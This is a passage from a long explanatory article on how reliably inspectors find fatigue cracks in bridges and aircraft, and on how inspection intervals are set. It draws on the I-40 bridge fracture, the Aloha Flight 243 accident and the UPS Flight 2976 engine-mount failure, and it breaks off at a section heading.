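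The inspectors' own characteristics explained little. An extra hour of inspection added about 4 points. Training and warmer weather helped slightly, while more experienced inspectors did slightly worse. Most of the inspectors told Campbell and colleagues that they had seen very few real fatigue cracks in their careers, which may be why experience did not help. Inspectors who report no cracks on a real bridge also rarely find out whether they missed any.

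Inspectors probably perform worse on real bridges. The Purdue inspectors knew they were taking a test, and there were nearly half as many cracks as specimens. An inspector who has examined hundreds of sound welds has less reason to expect a crack in the next one.

### The FHWA's study of 49 inspectors

The FHWA's earlier *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001) suggested that the problem extended beyond cracks. In that study, 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies carried out ten tasks on seven bridges. Six were routine inspections, in which they rated the condition of the deck, superstructure and supports on the national scale from 0 to 9.

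Inspectors assigned up to five different ratings to the same part of the same bridge. The FHWA predicted that 68% of ratings would fall within one point of the average and 95% within two, so a part that should get a 5 could easily get a 4 or a 6. A one-point error could wrongly qualify a bridge for the longer inspection intervals described in the previous section.

Two other tasks were in-depth inspections, which are supposed to find defects that a routine inspection would miss. The study concluded that they were unlikely to do so by eye alone. *Visual Inspection of Highway Bridges* (Graybeal, Phares and Rolander, 2002) reports that inspectors generally noted widespread deterioration but were unlikely to detect local defects such as cracks in welds. More thorough inspectors did better in one of the tasks. Spending more time, using a flashlight and being comfortable with heights may also have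 helped.

### The crack in the I-40 bridge

The Hernando de Soto Bridge carries Interstate 40 over the Mississippi at Memphis. On 11 May 2021, inspectors from the contractor Michael Baker International found a fracture in one of the two tie girders, the steel boxes that hold the ends of each arch together. One of them called 911, and the authorities closed the bridge within hours. It reopened on 2 August after repairs costing about $10 million.

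*I-40 Hernando deSoto Bridge Fracture Investigation* (Santosuosso, McGormley and colleagues, 2021) traced the fracture to two weld repairs made before the bridge opened in about 1973. Hydrogen trapped in the hot metal had cracked both repairs, probably within hours. The cracks were 6¾ and 8 inches long, on the inside of the box. An ultrasonic inspection in 1982 missed both, although it recorded a flaw in the same weld that proved to be a crack only 5/32 inch (4 mm) long.

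The investigators found no fatigue growth. The crack stayed the same size for years and then lengthened in three sudden jumps, probably when cold weather and heavy traffic combined to raise the load:

1. The first jump joined the two cracks but did not reach the outside of the box.
2. The second broke through to the outside. By the investigators' measurements, the crack then ran up all but the top 6½ inches of a side plate about 32 inches high.
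3. The third, after May 2019, cut through the rest of that plate and the top of the box.

After the fracture, the steady load stressed the remaining steel to about 88,000 pounds per square inch, up from 40,000. The steel's yield strength was at least 110,000.

A kayaker's photograph from 2016 appears to show the crack after its second jump in length. A drone operated by Michael Baker filmed it clearly in May 2019, but nobody acted on the video. The state's own inspector reported no problem with the girder that September or a year later, according to ENR's *Arkansas DOT Rejects Terminated Employee Safety Concerns Over Incomplete Bridge Inspection*. So the crack was visible for about two years at least, and probably for five.

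The crack was about 25 inches long, more than four times the Purdue *a*<sub>90</sub>, so it was not near the limit of human vision. A POD curve applies only to places that inspectors examine, so it doesn't measure the chance that they will skip a place or be unable to get close to it.

Equipment World's *Inspection Failure* summarises the state's investigation. The same inspector was responsible for that part of the bridge in 2016, 2017, 2019 and 2020, and a colleague inspected it for the first time in 2018. Managers had not acted properly on complaints about the first inspector, and the inspection reports did not show who had examined which part. The state dismissed the first inspector. He blamed unsafe inspection equipment, but the state rejected that explanation.

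Repeated inspections protect a structure much less when the same person does them. The average inspector in the Purdue study missed 35% of the cracks. If four inspections each had an independent 35% chance of missing a crack, all four would miss it only 1.5% of the time. But an inspector who skips a girder one year will probably skip it the next year too.

Arkansas's chief engineer told the state's highway commissioners that federal reviewers had never rated the inspection programme noncompliant, according to Land Line's *I-40 bridge shutdown being examined by U.S. DOT and FHWA*. After the I-40 bridge closed, a federal assessment criticised the lack of highly qualified engineers overseeing the inspections (5NEWS, 2021).

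### What has changed since

Arkansas now rotates its inspectors, according to a presentation by its transportation director (Tudor, 2022, in *National Roadshow Series*). But rotation would not have helped find cracks still hidden inside the box. Tests after the closure found hydrogen cracks in 12 other welds on the bridge, and visual inspection could not detect these cracks, according to an online notice from Missouri's transportation department (MoDOT).

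In December 2021 the FHWA ordered states to check similar welds in the main tension members of their bridges, unless they had records of an earlier check. The FHWA's *Non-Destructive Evaluation of Fracture Critical Members Fabricated from AASHTO M244 Grade 100* (2022) told states that ultrasound would satisfy the order, but warned that the welding code set no minimum performance for ultrasonic inspectors.

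*Bridge Preservation Using Non-Destructive Testing on T1 Steel* (Transportation Research Board, 2025) reports that Kentucky tested more than 2,000 welds and found flaws that the code would reject in 3% to 19% of them, depending on the bridge. On the Commodore Barry Bridge near Philadelphia, 113 of 725 welds had such flaws, though not all were cracks. Inspectors there first had to pass a practical test on blocks containing hydrogen cracks or similar defects, and every two weeks an independent reviewer retested some of the welds they had inspected.

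Campbell and colleagues had recommended a practical test for visual inspectors too, such as requiring them to find 70% of the cracks on a test course. More than half of the cracks in the Purdue test were 2½ inches or shorter, so an inspector could meet such a standard and still miss many of the longest ones. Setting higher pass marks for longer cracks would avoid this.

Such tests are still needed when inspectors use drones. A drone can bring a camera close to a girder, as one did at Memphis in 2019, but someone still has to notice the crack in the pictures. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Performance in Visual Inspection of Steel Bridge Members*, a later study by Campbell at Purdue, compared hands-on inspection with four drone-assisted inspections in the field and 19 at a desk, using the same specimens. Results again varied widely between inspectors.

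## How inspection intervals are calculated and made mandatory for aircraft

Inspectors will miss some cracks, so an inspection schedule has to give them more than one chance to find each crack. To set the interval, engineers calculate how many flights a crack takes to grow from the detectable size to the critical size, then divide that number by a safety factor. The US Air Force sets the factor at two. US civil rules let the manufacturer choose the factor, but the law requires airlines to follow the resulting intervals.

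### The half-life rule

The US Air Force's *MIL-STD-1530C*, its 2005 standard for structural integrity, sets two limits. The first inspection must come at or before half the time that the assumed starting crack takes to reach critical size. Later inspections must follow at intervals of no more than half the time that a crack takes to grow from detectable to critical size. As formulas, the limits are:

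first inspection = *T*<sub>c</sub>/2

repeat interval = (*T*<sub>c</sub> − *T*<sub>d</sub>)/2

*T*<sub>c</sub> is the age at which the assumed crack becomes critical, and *T*<sub>d</sub> is the age at which it becomes detectable. The US Air Force kept both limits in the 2016 edition. Its *In-Service Inspection Crack Size Assumptions for Metallic Structures* (2018) requires engineers to use *a*<sub>90/95</sub>, the cautious measure from the previous section, as the detectable crack size.

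Engineers calculate the two limits from different starting crack sizes. Before the first inspection, they assume the part has a manufacturing defect, usually 0.05 inches. After an inspection that finds nothing, they must assume the part still contains a crack just below the detectable size, according to the US Air Force's *Damage Tolerance Inspection Methodology for Slow Crack Growth Metallic Structure* (2012). The detectable size is usually larger than the assumed manufacturing defect, so the repeat interval is usually shorter than the time before the first inspection.

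The Air Force says most aircraft need these inspections, although designers try to make them unnecessary. For slow-crack-growth structures, designers aim for an assumed crack to take two service lifetimes to become critical, which puts the first inspection at the end of the first lifetime. Aircraft still need inspections when fatigue tests reveal weak spots that the analysis missed, crews fly harder than planned, the Air Force keeps aircraft longer than intended, or someone discovers a fault in the material or manufacture.

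Dividing by two guarantees inspectors two chances to find a crack as it grows from detectable to critical size. An interval as long as that whole window would guarantee only one, as in the first section's example. But if a crack is just too small to find at one inspection, the next inspection comes halfway through the window and the one after that comes at the very end, when the part is about to break.

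### The worked example

In the earlier worked example, a 1.27 mm crack took about 68,900 flights to become critical, the last 18,900 of them after it reached 5 mm. If inspectors can reliably find a 5 mm crack, the first inspection is due by about 34,500 flights and the repeat interval is about 9,500 flights. For an aircraft making 2,000 flights a year, the first inspection is due by about 17 years, with repeat inspections about every five years.

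The table follows the assumed crack through this schedule. The chances of detection come from the previous section's logistic formula, fitted to Air Force figures for one eddy-current method. With that method, inspectors find half of all 1.9 mm cracks and 90% of 3.8 mm cracks, and the *a*<sub>90/95</sub> is about 5 mm.

| Inspection | Flights | Crack length (mm) | Estimated chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
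| First | 34,500 | 2.9 | 80% |
| Second | 44,000 | 4.0 | 91% |
| Third | 53,500 | 5.8 | 97% |
| Fourth | 63,000 | 9.0 | 99% |
| Fifth | 72,500 | Part already broken | – |

Two inspections fall inside the window, as intended under the rule. The two earlier inspections come before the crack reaches 5 mm, so they aren't expected to find it. They are more useful for parts that are worse than assumed. A starting crack of between about 1.8 and 2.9 mm would be at least 5 mm long by the first inspection but not yet critical. A larger one would break the part before the first inspection, as the forging lap in the F-111 did.

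A better inspection method lengthens the repeat interval but doesn't change when the first inspection is due. If inspectors could reliably find 2.5 mm cracks, the window would grow to about 40,000 flights and the repeat interval to about 20,000. Quite simple equipment can make a large difference. The next table applies the worked example's growth rates to the Air Force's detectable crack sizes for eddy-current inspection along the edge of an aluminium part.

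| Method | Detectable size | Repeat interval (flights) |
|---|---|---|
| Pencil probe, freehand | 0.25 inches (6.4 mm) | 6,600 |
| Pencil probe with an edge guide | 0.20 inches (5.1 mm) | 9,300 |
| Probe in a purpose-built fixture | 0.15 inches (3.8 mm) | 13,200 |
| Bull-nose edge probe | 0.08 inches (2.0 mm) | 23,900 |

These sizes apply only if the inspector can see the spot without a mirror and move the probe freely, and if thick paint has been removed. An engineer who wants to assume a smaller size must normally demonstrate it in a trial.

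The factor of two also has to cover errors in the growth calculation, and it is too small to serve both purposes fully. If the stress range in the worked example were 26% higher than assumed, the crack would grow twice as fast and become critical at about 34,500 flights, just as the first inspection came due. The window for later inspections would shrink to about 9,500 flights, which guarantees only one chance to find the crack instead of two.

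For this reason the Air Force tracks how each aircraft is flown and adjusts its inspection dates. If the stress range were 10% above the design value, the first inspection in the example would come earlier, at about 25,900 flights, and the repeat interval would fall to about 7,100. An aircraft flown more gently can go longer before each inspection. The adjustment only works if someone reports changes in how the aircraft are flown, which the Air Force's training command failed to do for its T-38s.

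### Missing the same crack twice

If each inspection has a 90% chance of finding a crack, and the results are independent, the chance of missing it twice is

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%.

A third inspection would reduce this to 0.1%. Based on the more detailed figures in the table above, the chance of missing the crack at all four inspections is about 4 in a million.

That figure is much too optimistic. One inspector was involved in all the repeated misses on the I-40 bridge, but a crack can also stay hidden from everyone who uses the same method. The Air Force gives the example of cold-worked holes, where a crack can tunnel beneath the surface and emerge only when it is some distance from the hole. Until then, even a careful inspector who scans that surface may miss it every time.

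Suppose one crack in 20 is hidden in this way, and inspectors find 94.7% of the others. They still find 90% of all cracks at a single inspection, so a trial that counted only hits and misses would give the same result as before. But the chance of missing a crack twice is now

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053,

or about 5%, five times the first estimate. Further inspections by the same method can never bring it below 5%.

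A different inspection method may help more than a shorter interval. For example, cold-working a hole has little effect on a rotating probe that inspects it from the inside. The Air Force also requires an investigation whenever an inspection misses a crack of significant size. This is sensible because the same cause may lead inspections to miss cracks in other aircraft.

### Limits on the probability of failure

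The half-life rule treats every aircraft as if it had the assumed crack in the worst place. Most do not, so the rule does not estimate how likely a failure is. It also considers only one crack, while some old aircraft have many. AFGROW's *Deterministic Versus Probabilistic Approaches* explains that when the sizes of these cracks are unknown, cautious assumptions about each one can produce inspection intervals too short to be practical.

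Engineers can instead estimate the probability that the structure fails on a given flight. Tuegel (2020), in *Aircraft Structural Reliability and Risk Analysis Handbook*, does this by simulating the same part many times:

1. The computer picks a starting crack size, a fracture toughness and the highest stress in a flight, each from a range of likely values.
2. It grows the crack and checks whether that stress would break the part.
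3. At each inspection, it uses a POD curve to decide whether the inspector finds the crack. If so, it replaces the crack with a flaw of the size that repairs typically leave.
4. The share of simulated parts that fail on a given flight is the estimated probability of failure.

The Air Force considers a probability of catastrophic structural failure at or below 10<sup>−7</sup> per flight adequate for long-term operation, and one above 10<sup>−5</sup> unacceptable. For probabilities between these limits, it should consider reducing the risk by inspecting, repairing, modifying or replacing the structure, or by restricting how crews fly. A fleet of 500 aircraft making 300 flights each per year would lose one aircraft about every 67 years at the lower limit, and one every eight months at the upper limit.

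Service experience can't confirm that a fleet meets the lower limit. Ten years without a loss in this fleet would show only, with 95% confidence, that the probability was below about 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, which is twenty times the limit. The estimate therefore depends on the assumed ranges, and especially on how often very large starting cracks occur.

The Air Force guards against this weakness through its standard, under which engineers use the simulation mainly to decide whether an interval needs to be shorter than the half-life rule allows. They also use it to estimate when cracks will appear in so many places that inspection can no longer keep the aircraft safe (see the next section). The FAA is also cautious. It accepts a probabilistic analysis for structures with several load paths, but only if the manufacturer shows that losing the aircraft is extremely improbable and bases the statistics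 on tests or service experience.

### The civil rule, 14 CFR 25.571

For airliners, the main US rule is section 25.571 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR). Since 1978 it has required manufacturers of new types to evaluate their damage tolerance. The FAA's guidance on the rule, *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011), explains that the evaluation must cover all structure whose failure could contribute to the loss of the aircraft. The evaluation must consider corrosion and accidental damage as well as fatigue.

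For civil aircraft, the FAA asks for a crack growth calculation that gives "a practical basis" for the inspection programme, but its rule does not require repeat inspections at half the growth time. Manufacturers may use average material properties in the calculation, so some parts will crack faster than calculated, and the interval has to allow for them. For corrosion and accidental damage, manufacturers mostly set intervals by comparing them with what has worked on earlier aircraft.

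The date of the first inspection caused a long argument in the 1990s. The FAA proposed that for all structures, this date should depend on how long a crack takes to grow from a "rogue flaw", a manufacturing defect that escapes factory inspection. According to the FAA's *Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (1998), many commenters objected that this would bring detailed inspections forward and greatly increase costs without much benefit, because fatigue tests and service experience already gave adequate dates for common designs.

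American and European manufacturers' associations, together with an FAA advisory group on ageing aircraft, proposed a compromise. Manufacturers would have to assume a rogue flaw only in structures with a single load path, or where they could not show that an airline would find and repair a broken element before the rest of the structure failed. The FAA put the compromise into the rule. The American association, at Boeing's request, then objected that the compromise belonged in the guidance. The FAA refused to move it because it considered rogue flaws too important to address only in guidance, which is not mandatory.

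The compromise is reasonable where a broken element is easy to find. For those structures, manufacturers can still set the first inspection using fatigue tests and a scatter factor, which is essentially the safe-life method.

Manufacturers can also use safe-life design for a part if they show that damage tolerance is impractical. The FAA gives landing gear as an example. The scatter factor starts from a base value of 3, which the manufacturer must adjust for the variability of the metal, the number of specimens and the severity of the test loads. This adjustment can be large for landing gear, because high-strength steel needs a much larger factor than aluminium.

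### How an interval binds an airline

An aircraft's maintenance instructions have a section called the airworthiness limitations, where the manufacturer must list the inspections and replacement times needed to prevent catastrophic fatigue failure. Operators must follow these limitations under 14 CFR 91.403(c). An airline that wants a different inspection or interval needs approval from the FAA, which checks that the alternative still meets the aims of section 25.571. Intervals can become longer as well as shorter, as the next section describes for the MD-11.

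When a manufacturer finds that an inspection interval is too long for aircraft already in service, the FAA can impose a shorter one through an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; MHI RJ Aviation ULC* (2026) proposes such a directive for several CRJ regional jet models. New damage tolerance analyses had shown that the aircraft needed stricter inspections than the manufacturer first assumed, so the manufacturer changed four limitations and added four more.

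The proposed directive would affect 589 aircraft registered in the United States. Airlines would have 30 days to revise their maintenance programmes, at an estimated average cost of $7,650 per airline. If an earlier repair made one of the new inspections impossible, the airline would have to ask for approval of another method.

The process is slow. The manufacturer issued the stricter limits in June 2024, Transport Canada made them mandatory in May 2025, and the FAA published its proposal in March 2026, with 45 days for comments. An American airline that waited for the FAA's order would therefore have kept the old intervals for at least 22 months. The safety factor in the original interval helps cover such delays, which leaves less margin for missed cracks.

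A directive can also restore inspections that airlines thought they had finished. In February 2026 the FAA proposed a directive for the Airbus A350 to address combined corrosion and fatigue damage in the horizontal tailplane. Airlines could previously stop the repeated inspections after carrying out a specified repair, but under the proposal the repair would no longer be enough to end them.

### Repairs and alterations

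The 1978 rule covered new types, and from the 1980s the FAA also required inspection programmes for most older large airliners. But for decades these programmes often covered only the structure as it left the factory, and not the many repairs and alterations an airliner receives during its life.

A repair can invalidate the original calculation. A riveted patch adds holes where cracks can start and changes the stress around them. It may also cover the skin beneath, as the reinforcing plate covered the crack in the Elba Comet. The repaired area needs its own crack-growth calculation and possibly a different inspection method.

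In 2005 the FAA told airlines to include repairs and alterations in their damage tolerance inspections by 20 December 2010. The rule applied to turbine-powered aircraft with at least 30 passenger seats or a payload of at least 7,500 pounds. Airlines could not easily comply, because the manufacturers held the necessary data on stresses and materials.

The Federal Register's *Damage Tolerance Data for Repairs and Alterations* (2007) sets out the rule that dealt with this. Manufacturers, and other companies with approved designs for alterations, had to supply:

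- lists of the structure in which fatigue cracks could contribute to a catastrophic failure
- inspection methods and times for their published repairs and their alterations
- guidelines for evaluating all other repairs
- schedules for carrying out the work

The FAA expected little or no overall cost because the rule moved work from airlines to manufacturers, who could spread it over more aircraft. This division of labour makes sense, but airlines still had to survey their aircraft to identify existing repairs.

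### The 2023 recommendations

The FAA later became concerned about another simplification, the assumption that only one crack grows at a structural detail. The agency had seen cases in service where several cracks grew at the same detail. Each crack can make the others grow faster, so an interval calculated for a single crack may be too long. In the worked example, if neighbouring cracks doubled the crack's growth rate once it passed 5 mm, the window would fall from 18,900 flights to 9,450, and inspectors would lose their second chance to find the crack.

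The FAA asked the Transport Airplane Metallic and Composite Structures Working Group, an advisory group of eight manufacturers and four airlines, how to address crack interaction. The group's *Recommendation Report to FAA Crack Interaction* (2023) advised against changing the rule and recommended two small additions to the guidance: a definition of crack interaction and a reminder that cracking can involve several sites. Most members opposed adding examples or acceptable methods because they feared that regulators would treat these as requirements.

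The group also considered whether the main guidance on section 25.571 should explain how to set repeat intervals. The FAA already had such advice in a circular about problems found in service, which describes the interval as "typically a fraction" of the time from detectable to critical size. All four airlines wanted similar advice in the main guidance, where designers of new aircraft would be more likely to see it. The FAA and the other participating aviation authorities agreed but had no vote, and all eight manufacturers voted against adding it.

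Five of the manufacturers argued that repeat intervals were a general matter outside the group's task, and that the existing guidance already made clear that inspection programmes need them. They had a point about the task, which Delta acknowledged even though it supported the proposal. But the airlines had the better case on the substance, because the guidance would not have been binding and smaller companies that design alterations may not have a large manufacturer's experience in choosing a safe fraction.

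## Backup load paths and cracks in several places: Aloha Flight 243 and UPS Flight 2976

Even a good inspection schedule misses some cracks. Fail-safe structure protects against these by giving the load another path when a part breaks, which the Silver Bridge lacked. This works only if the backup is sound when it takes the load. In an old aircraft, the backup may be cracked too, because it has been through as many flights as the part it protects.

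### Multiple load paths and crack arrest

In a structure with multiple load paths, separate members share the load, and if one breaks, the others carry all of it. An engine mount with two lugs (rings of metal that hold a bolt) is an example. In its guidance, the FAA tells designers to give multiple load paths high priority.

A crack-arrest structure is continuous, like the skin of an airliner's cabin, but has straps or frames fastened across the likely path of a crack. If a crack in the skin reaches its critical size and runs into a strap, the strap takes over part of the load, which lowers the stress intensity at the crack tip and stops the crack. According to Tiffany and colleagues, the Comet's cabin had neither straps nor frames tied directly to the skin, so nothing stopped its cracks. Boeing tested the 737's fuselage by driving blades into it. A crack two bays long (a bay is the space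 between two frames) stopped as intended, even with the middle frame broken.

Fail-safe design has a good record against sudden damage. Tiffany and colleagues count about 500 cases in the United States between 1963 and 1989 in which parts of an engine burst through its casing. Few of these aircraft were lost, which they credit to fail-safe design. In 2008 an explosion, apparently of an oxygen bottle, tore open the fuselage of a Qantas Boeing 747, which landed with nobody hurt.

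Backups help much less when one event can damage all of them. In 1989 a fragment from a DC-10's engine cut through an 8-inch-wide passage that held the lines of all three hydraulic systems, and the aircraft crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa. Fatigue can also damage several load paths, though more slowly, because neighbouring members usually have similar holes and stresses and are the same age.

### The Dan-Air 707 and the life of a backup

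On 14 May 1977 a Boeing 707 freighter flown by the British airline Dan-Air lost the right half of its tailplane while approaching Lusaka, Zambia. All six people aboard died. A fatigue crack had cut through the upper edge of the tailplane's rear spar, one of the main beams along its span. The rest of the spar was supposed to carry the load until an inspection found the break, but it failed before that happened. Tiffany and colleagues list the accident among those caused by high local stresses that the designers had not anticipated.

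Tiffany and colleagues say that a structure with multiple load paths must keep its required strength for a safe period after one path fails, no matter when that failure occurs.

The worked example from the earlier sections shows how short this period can be. Suppose two identical members share a load equally, each with a 1.27 mm starting crack and the same stresses as before. If one breaks, the stress in the other doubles. The required load then produces 300 MPa instead of 150 MPa, and the critical crack size in the surviving member falls to

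*a* = (30/300)²/π ≈ 0.0032 m, or 3.2 mm.

With both members intact, the critical size is 12.7 mm. If one member broke on the first day, the crack in the other would grow eight times as fast as normal and reach 3.2 mm after about 4,600 flights. Inspectors would have to find the broken member before then.

If neither member breaks early, both cracks reach 3.2 mm after about 37,100 flights. From then on, if one member broke, the other could no longer carry the required load. Yet neither crack reaches 12.7 mm until about 68,900 flights, so the aircraft could make another 31,800 flights with no sign that it had lost its backup. Inspectors who can reliably find only cracks of 5 mm or longer might also miss the loss.

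### Aloha Flight 243

Crack-arrest structure also depends on sound metal. On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was flying at 24,000 feet from Hilo to Honolulu when about 18 feet of its upper fuselage tore away. The escaping air swept a flight attendant out of the cabin to her death. The pilots landed on Maui with everyone else alive. The aircraft had made 89,680 flights, about 15,000 more than Boeing's original design goal. Most were short trips between islands.

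The skin panels overlapped along the length of the cabin, and Boeing had joined them with adhesive and rivets. Where the adhesive failed, the rivets carried its share of the load. Small fatigue cracks grew from many rivet holes in the same row and joined into one large crack.

The crack in Aloha Flight 243's fuselage should have stopped after two bays. According to Tiffany and colleagues, it kept growing because of small cracks at the rivet holes in several bays ahead of it. Boeing's blade tests could not have revealed this problem in a fuselage without such cracks.

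In 1991, Jim Maclin of Boeing reported tests on riveted aluminium panels with a large, arrested crack. Cracks of only about 0.02 to 0.04 inches (0.5 to 1 mm) at the holes ahead of the large crack reduced the panels' residual strength by 20 to 30%.

The loss is so large mainly because of where the small cracks are. If holes 4 mm wide are 25 mm apart, cracks of 0.5 to 1 mm on both sides of each hole remove only 5 to 10% of the metal between holes. But the strip of metal between the large crack and the next hole is already the most highly stressed part of the skin, and a small crack at the hole weakens it from the other side. When the strip breaks, the large crack reaches the hole and joins another small crack on the far side. The longer crack puts even more stress on the next strip. The crack can run along the row this way and pass a strap that would have stopped it in skin without the small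 cracks.

Tiffany and colleagues attribute two major accidents directly to widespread fatigue damage, which means cracks in so many places that the structure loses its required residual strength. The accidents were Aloha Flight 243 and the loss of a US Forest Service C-130A in June 2002. After both, the NTSB criticised the FAA for not making recommended inspections and maintenance mandatory.

### An operating limit for old aircraft

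More inspections would have helped Aloha, but they are a poor long-term solution to widespread fatigue damage. A crack of 0.02 to 0.04 inches is a quarter to half the smallest crack size listed for Air Force eddy-current methods in the previous section. Rivet heads can also hide such cracks from view.

Suppose a joint has 50 cracked holes and an inspector has a 5% chance of finding each crack. The chance of finding at least one is

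1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.92,

or 92%. That would be a valuable warning, but the inspector would find only two or three of the 50 cracks on average. Repairing those few holes would leave the joint almost as weak as before, so the airline would need to open up the whole joint or replace it.

Inspection works better when cracks grow large before they become dangerous. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a fitting that joins the outer wing of the C-130 to its centre section. When a crack at one bolt hole reached about 0.085 inches, it suddenly ran across the metal around the hole and stopped at about 2 inches, which was long enough for inspectors to find easily. The fitting lost its required strength only if three neighbouring holes had failed this way, so the Air Force could keep aircraft flying under inspection while it replaced the fittings.

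The FAA was slow to introduce a firm operating limit. In 1998 it began to require evidence from a full-scale fatigue test that widespread fatigue damage would not occur in a new aircraft type within its design goal. Airlines could still fly aircraft beyond that goal, as Aloha had done. In 2006 the FAA proposed mandatory operating limits, and its January 2011 guidance explains how manufacturers should set them.

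The manufacturer must now set a limit of validity, the number of flights or flying hours for which its engineering data support the maintenance programme. It must show that widespread fatigue damage is unlikely before this limit, and airlines may not fly the aircraft beyond it. The FAA does not let manufacturers rely on inspection alone where such damage could occur. They must specify when to replace or modify the structure, and may add inspections where practical.

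The limit in effect brings back safe-life design for the whole aircraft, while keeping the inspections for individual cracks. It has some of the weaknesses of a safe life, because the evidence comes mainly from a fatigue test of one airframe. Tiffany and colleagues call calculations of when cracks will start "notoriously unreliable", and prefer to take apart the test airframe and some heavily used aircraft and count the cracks. If a test lasting two design lifetimes produces no widespread damage, they think engineers can be quite confident that the limit is longer than one lifetime.

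An operator can extend a limit by replacing or modifying the weak structure, as the Air Force has done with the wings of several transport aircraft. But this takes years of planning and funding, and Tiffany and colleagues say that air forces, airlines and manufacturers have all been bad at predicting when they will need to do it.

### How UPS Flight 2976 lost its engine

A backup can also fail well before the aircraft reaches such a limit if one broken part overloads every load path. On 4 November 2025, UPS Flight 2976, a three-engine MD-11 freighter, was taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, for Honolulu. Just after the nose lifted, the left engine broke away with its pylon, the structure that attaches it to the wing. The engine passed over the fuselage, and fire broke out on the wing. The aircraft climbed about 30 feet before it hit a warehouse roof and crashed into buildings beyond the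 airport.

The crash of UPS Flight 2976 killed 15 people, including the three pilots and 12 people on the ground, one of whom died 51 days later (Homendy (2026), in *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976*).

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the UPS crash. Its case page, *UPS Flight 2976 Crash During Takeoff* (2026), listed no final report in late October 2026. In closing remarks at the hearing, the NTSB (2026) said it hoped to finish by May 2027. The physical sequence is fairly clear, but the findings about who should have prevented it are provisional.

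The rear of the pylon has two lugs, one directly in front of the other. Both hold the same steel bearing, and a bolt through the bearing connects them to a bracket under the wing. The bearing consists of a ball inside a ring called the race. NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* and Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) describe how the mount failed:

1. Fatigue cracks started all the way around a lubrication groove on the inside of the race. They grew outward until they covered about 75% of the eventual fracture surface. The rest then broke, splitting the race into a front half and a rear half.
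2. The broken race changed how the load was shared between the lugs, and fatigue cracks formed in their bores, the holes that held the bearing.
3. As the aircraft rotated for take-off, when the tension was highest, both lugs broke.

Each lug broke in two places. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes fatigue cracks at both breaks in the rear lug and at one break in the front lug. The front lug's other break, on the outboard side, showed only overload.

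Boeing had expected either lug to hold the engine if the other failed. But the two lugs shared a bearing, so a broken race could damage both. A hypothetical calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the race breaks in one aircraft in 50. Each lug then has a 10% chance of failing, but would otherwise be safe. Each lug therefore fails in one aircraft in 500. An engineer who treated the lugs as independent would expect both to fail in one aircraft in 250,000. The actual figure would be

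0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002,

or one in 5,000, which is 50 times as often. Even this is too optimistic, because when one lug breaks, its load passes to the other.

### Ten earlier bearing failures

Investigators found ten earlier cases of the same type of race breaking on MD-11s. AVweb's *Guest Post*, by the safety engineer Teresa Konopka, gives the flight counts for five of them. The last column of the table compares these counts with 19,900 flights, the point by which airlines originally had to make the first detailed inspection of the lugs.

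| Date | Flights made by the aircraft | Share of 19,900 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2002 | 8,515 | 43% |
| August 2007 | 8,663 | 44% |
| September 2007 | 6,058 | 30% |
| October 2008 | 11,172 | 56% |
| February 2009 | 13,650 | 69% |
| November 2025 (Flight 2976) | 21,043 | 106% |

The 2002 failure already showed that a broken race could damage a lug. The race had split in half and the front lug was bent, leaving a 0.032-inch gap between the tops of the two lugs. Boeing advised the operator to replace the bearing at once and the whole pylon bulkhead, which includes the lugs, at the next heavy maintenance visit. Aviation Week reports that investigators found no evidence that Boeing reviewed the case under its process for safety problems in service.

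In August 2007 FedEx reported a broken race to the FAA. Boeing approved the replacement of the bearing, but there is no evidence that it knew the old one had broken. A month later, a maintenance company found a broken race and a cracked lug on another operator's aircraft, the one with 6,058 flights. The crack was too large to grind out, so Boeing again recommended a new bulkhead.

This time Boeing did hold a safety review, which concluded that the failure was "not a safety issue". It gave the FAA three reasons:

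- An analysis of cracks in the lugs showed "practically no growth".
- If one lug failed, the other would hold.
- Mechanics made general and detailed visual inspections every 60 months on alternating schedules, so someone would look at the mount every 30 months.

The cracked lug was good evidence against the first reason. A crack too large to grind out had formed within 6,058 flights, so the analysis that predicted almost no growth had probably left out something important, such as the effect of the broken race. The second reason was also weak, because it assumed that whatever had damaged one lug would not damage the other.

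The third reason did not match UPS's practice. UPS required both visual inspections every 72 months. Mechanics last completed them on the aircraft of Flight 2976 on 28 October 2021, so the next ones were not yet due when it crashed four years later. Mechanics had lubricated the bearing 17 days before the crash, but that task was not an inspection for cracks.

### Warnings that left out the lugs

In May 2008 Boeing sent operators a service letter, a notice that manufacturers generally use for information rather than urgent safety problems. Boeing recommended a redesigned bearing without the groove and an updated check for a race that had moved out of place. But it mentioned only one failure, did not mention the cracked lug, and said existing inspections were sufficient. A month later Boeing told a maintenance company to remove and replace a pylon before an aircraft flew again, according to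 the Louisville television station WDRB (2026).

Boeing learned of three more failures within nine months of the letter. In one case, the lugs had deformed enough to leave a gap of 0.027 inches, although an eddy-current inspection found no cracks. Another involved a UPS aircraft, and Boeing added it to the 2007 safety case instead of opening a new one. In the revised letter of February 2011, Boeing described four broken races on three aircraft. It still omitted the damage to the lugs and said the failures would not endanger flight. Operators could still install the old type of bearing.

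Operators reported five of the ten failures only to Boeing, two only to the FAA and two to both. Nobody reported the most recent failure, on a FedEx aircraft in December 2022, to either. Boeing therefore received reports of seven failures and the FAA of four. Boeing's records of those seven were incomplete, and it no longer had its analysis of the 2002 failure.

Only two of the ten cases went through Boeing's formal safety process with the FAA, both under the same file. The process is supposed to pick out the important reports from the about 4,000 that Boeing submits each year, of which 50 to 100 lead to airworthiness directives. Once Boeing had classified the broken races as harmless, later cases looked like repeats of a known, minor problem, although each was further evidence that the classification might be wrong.

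### From 19,900 to 29,260 flights

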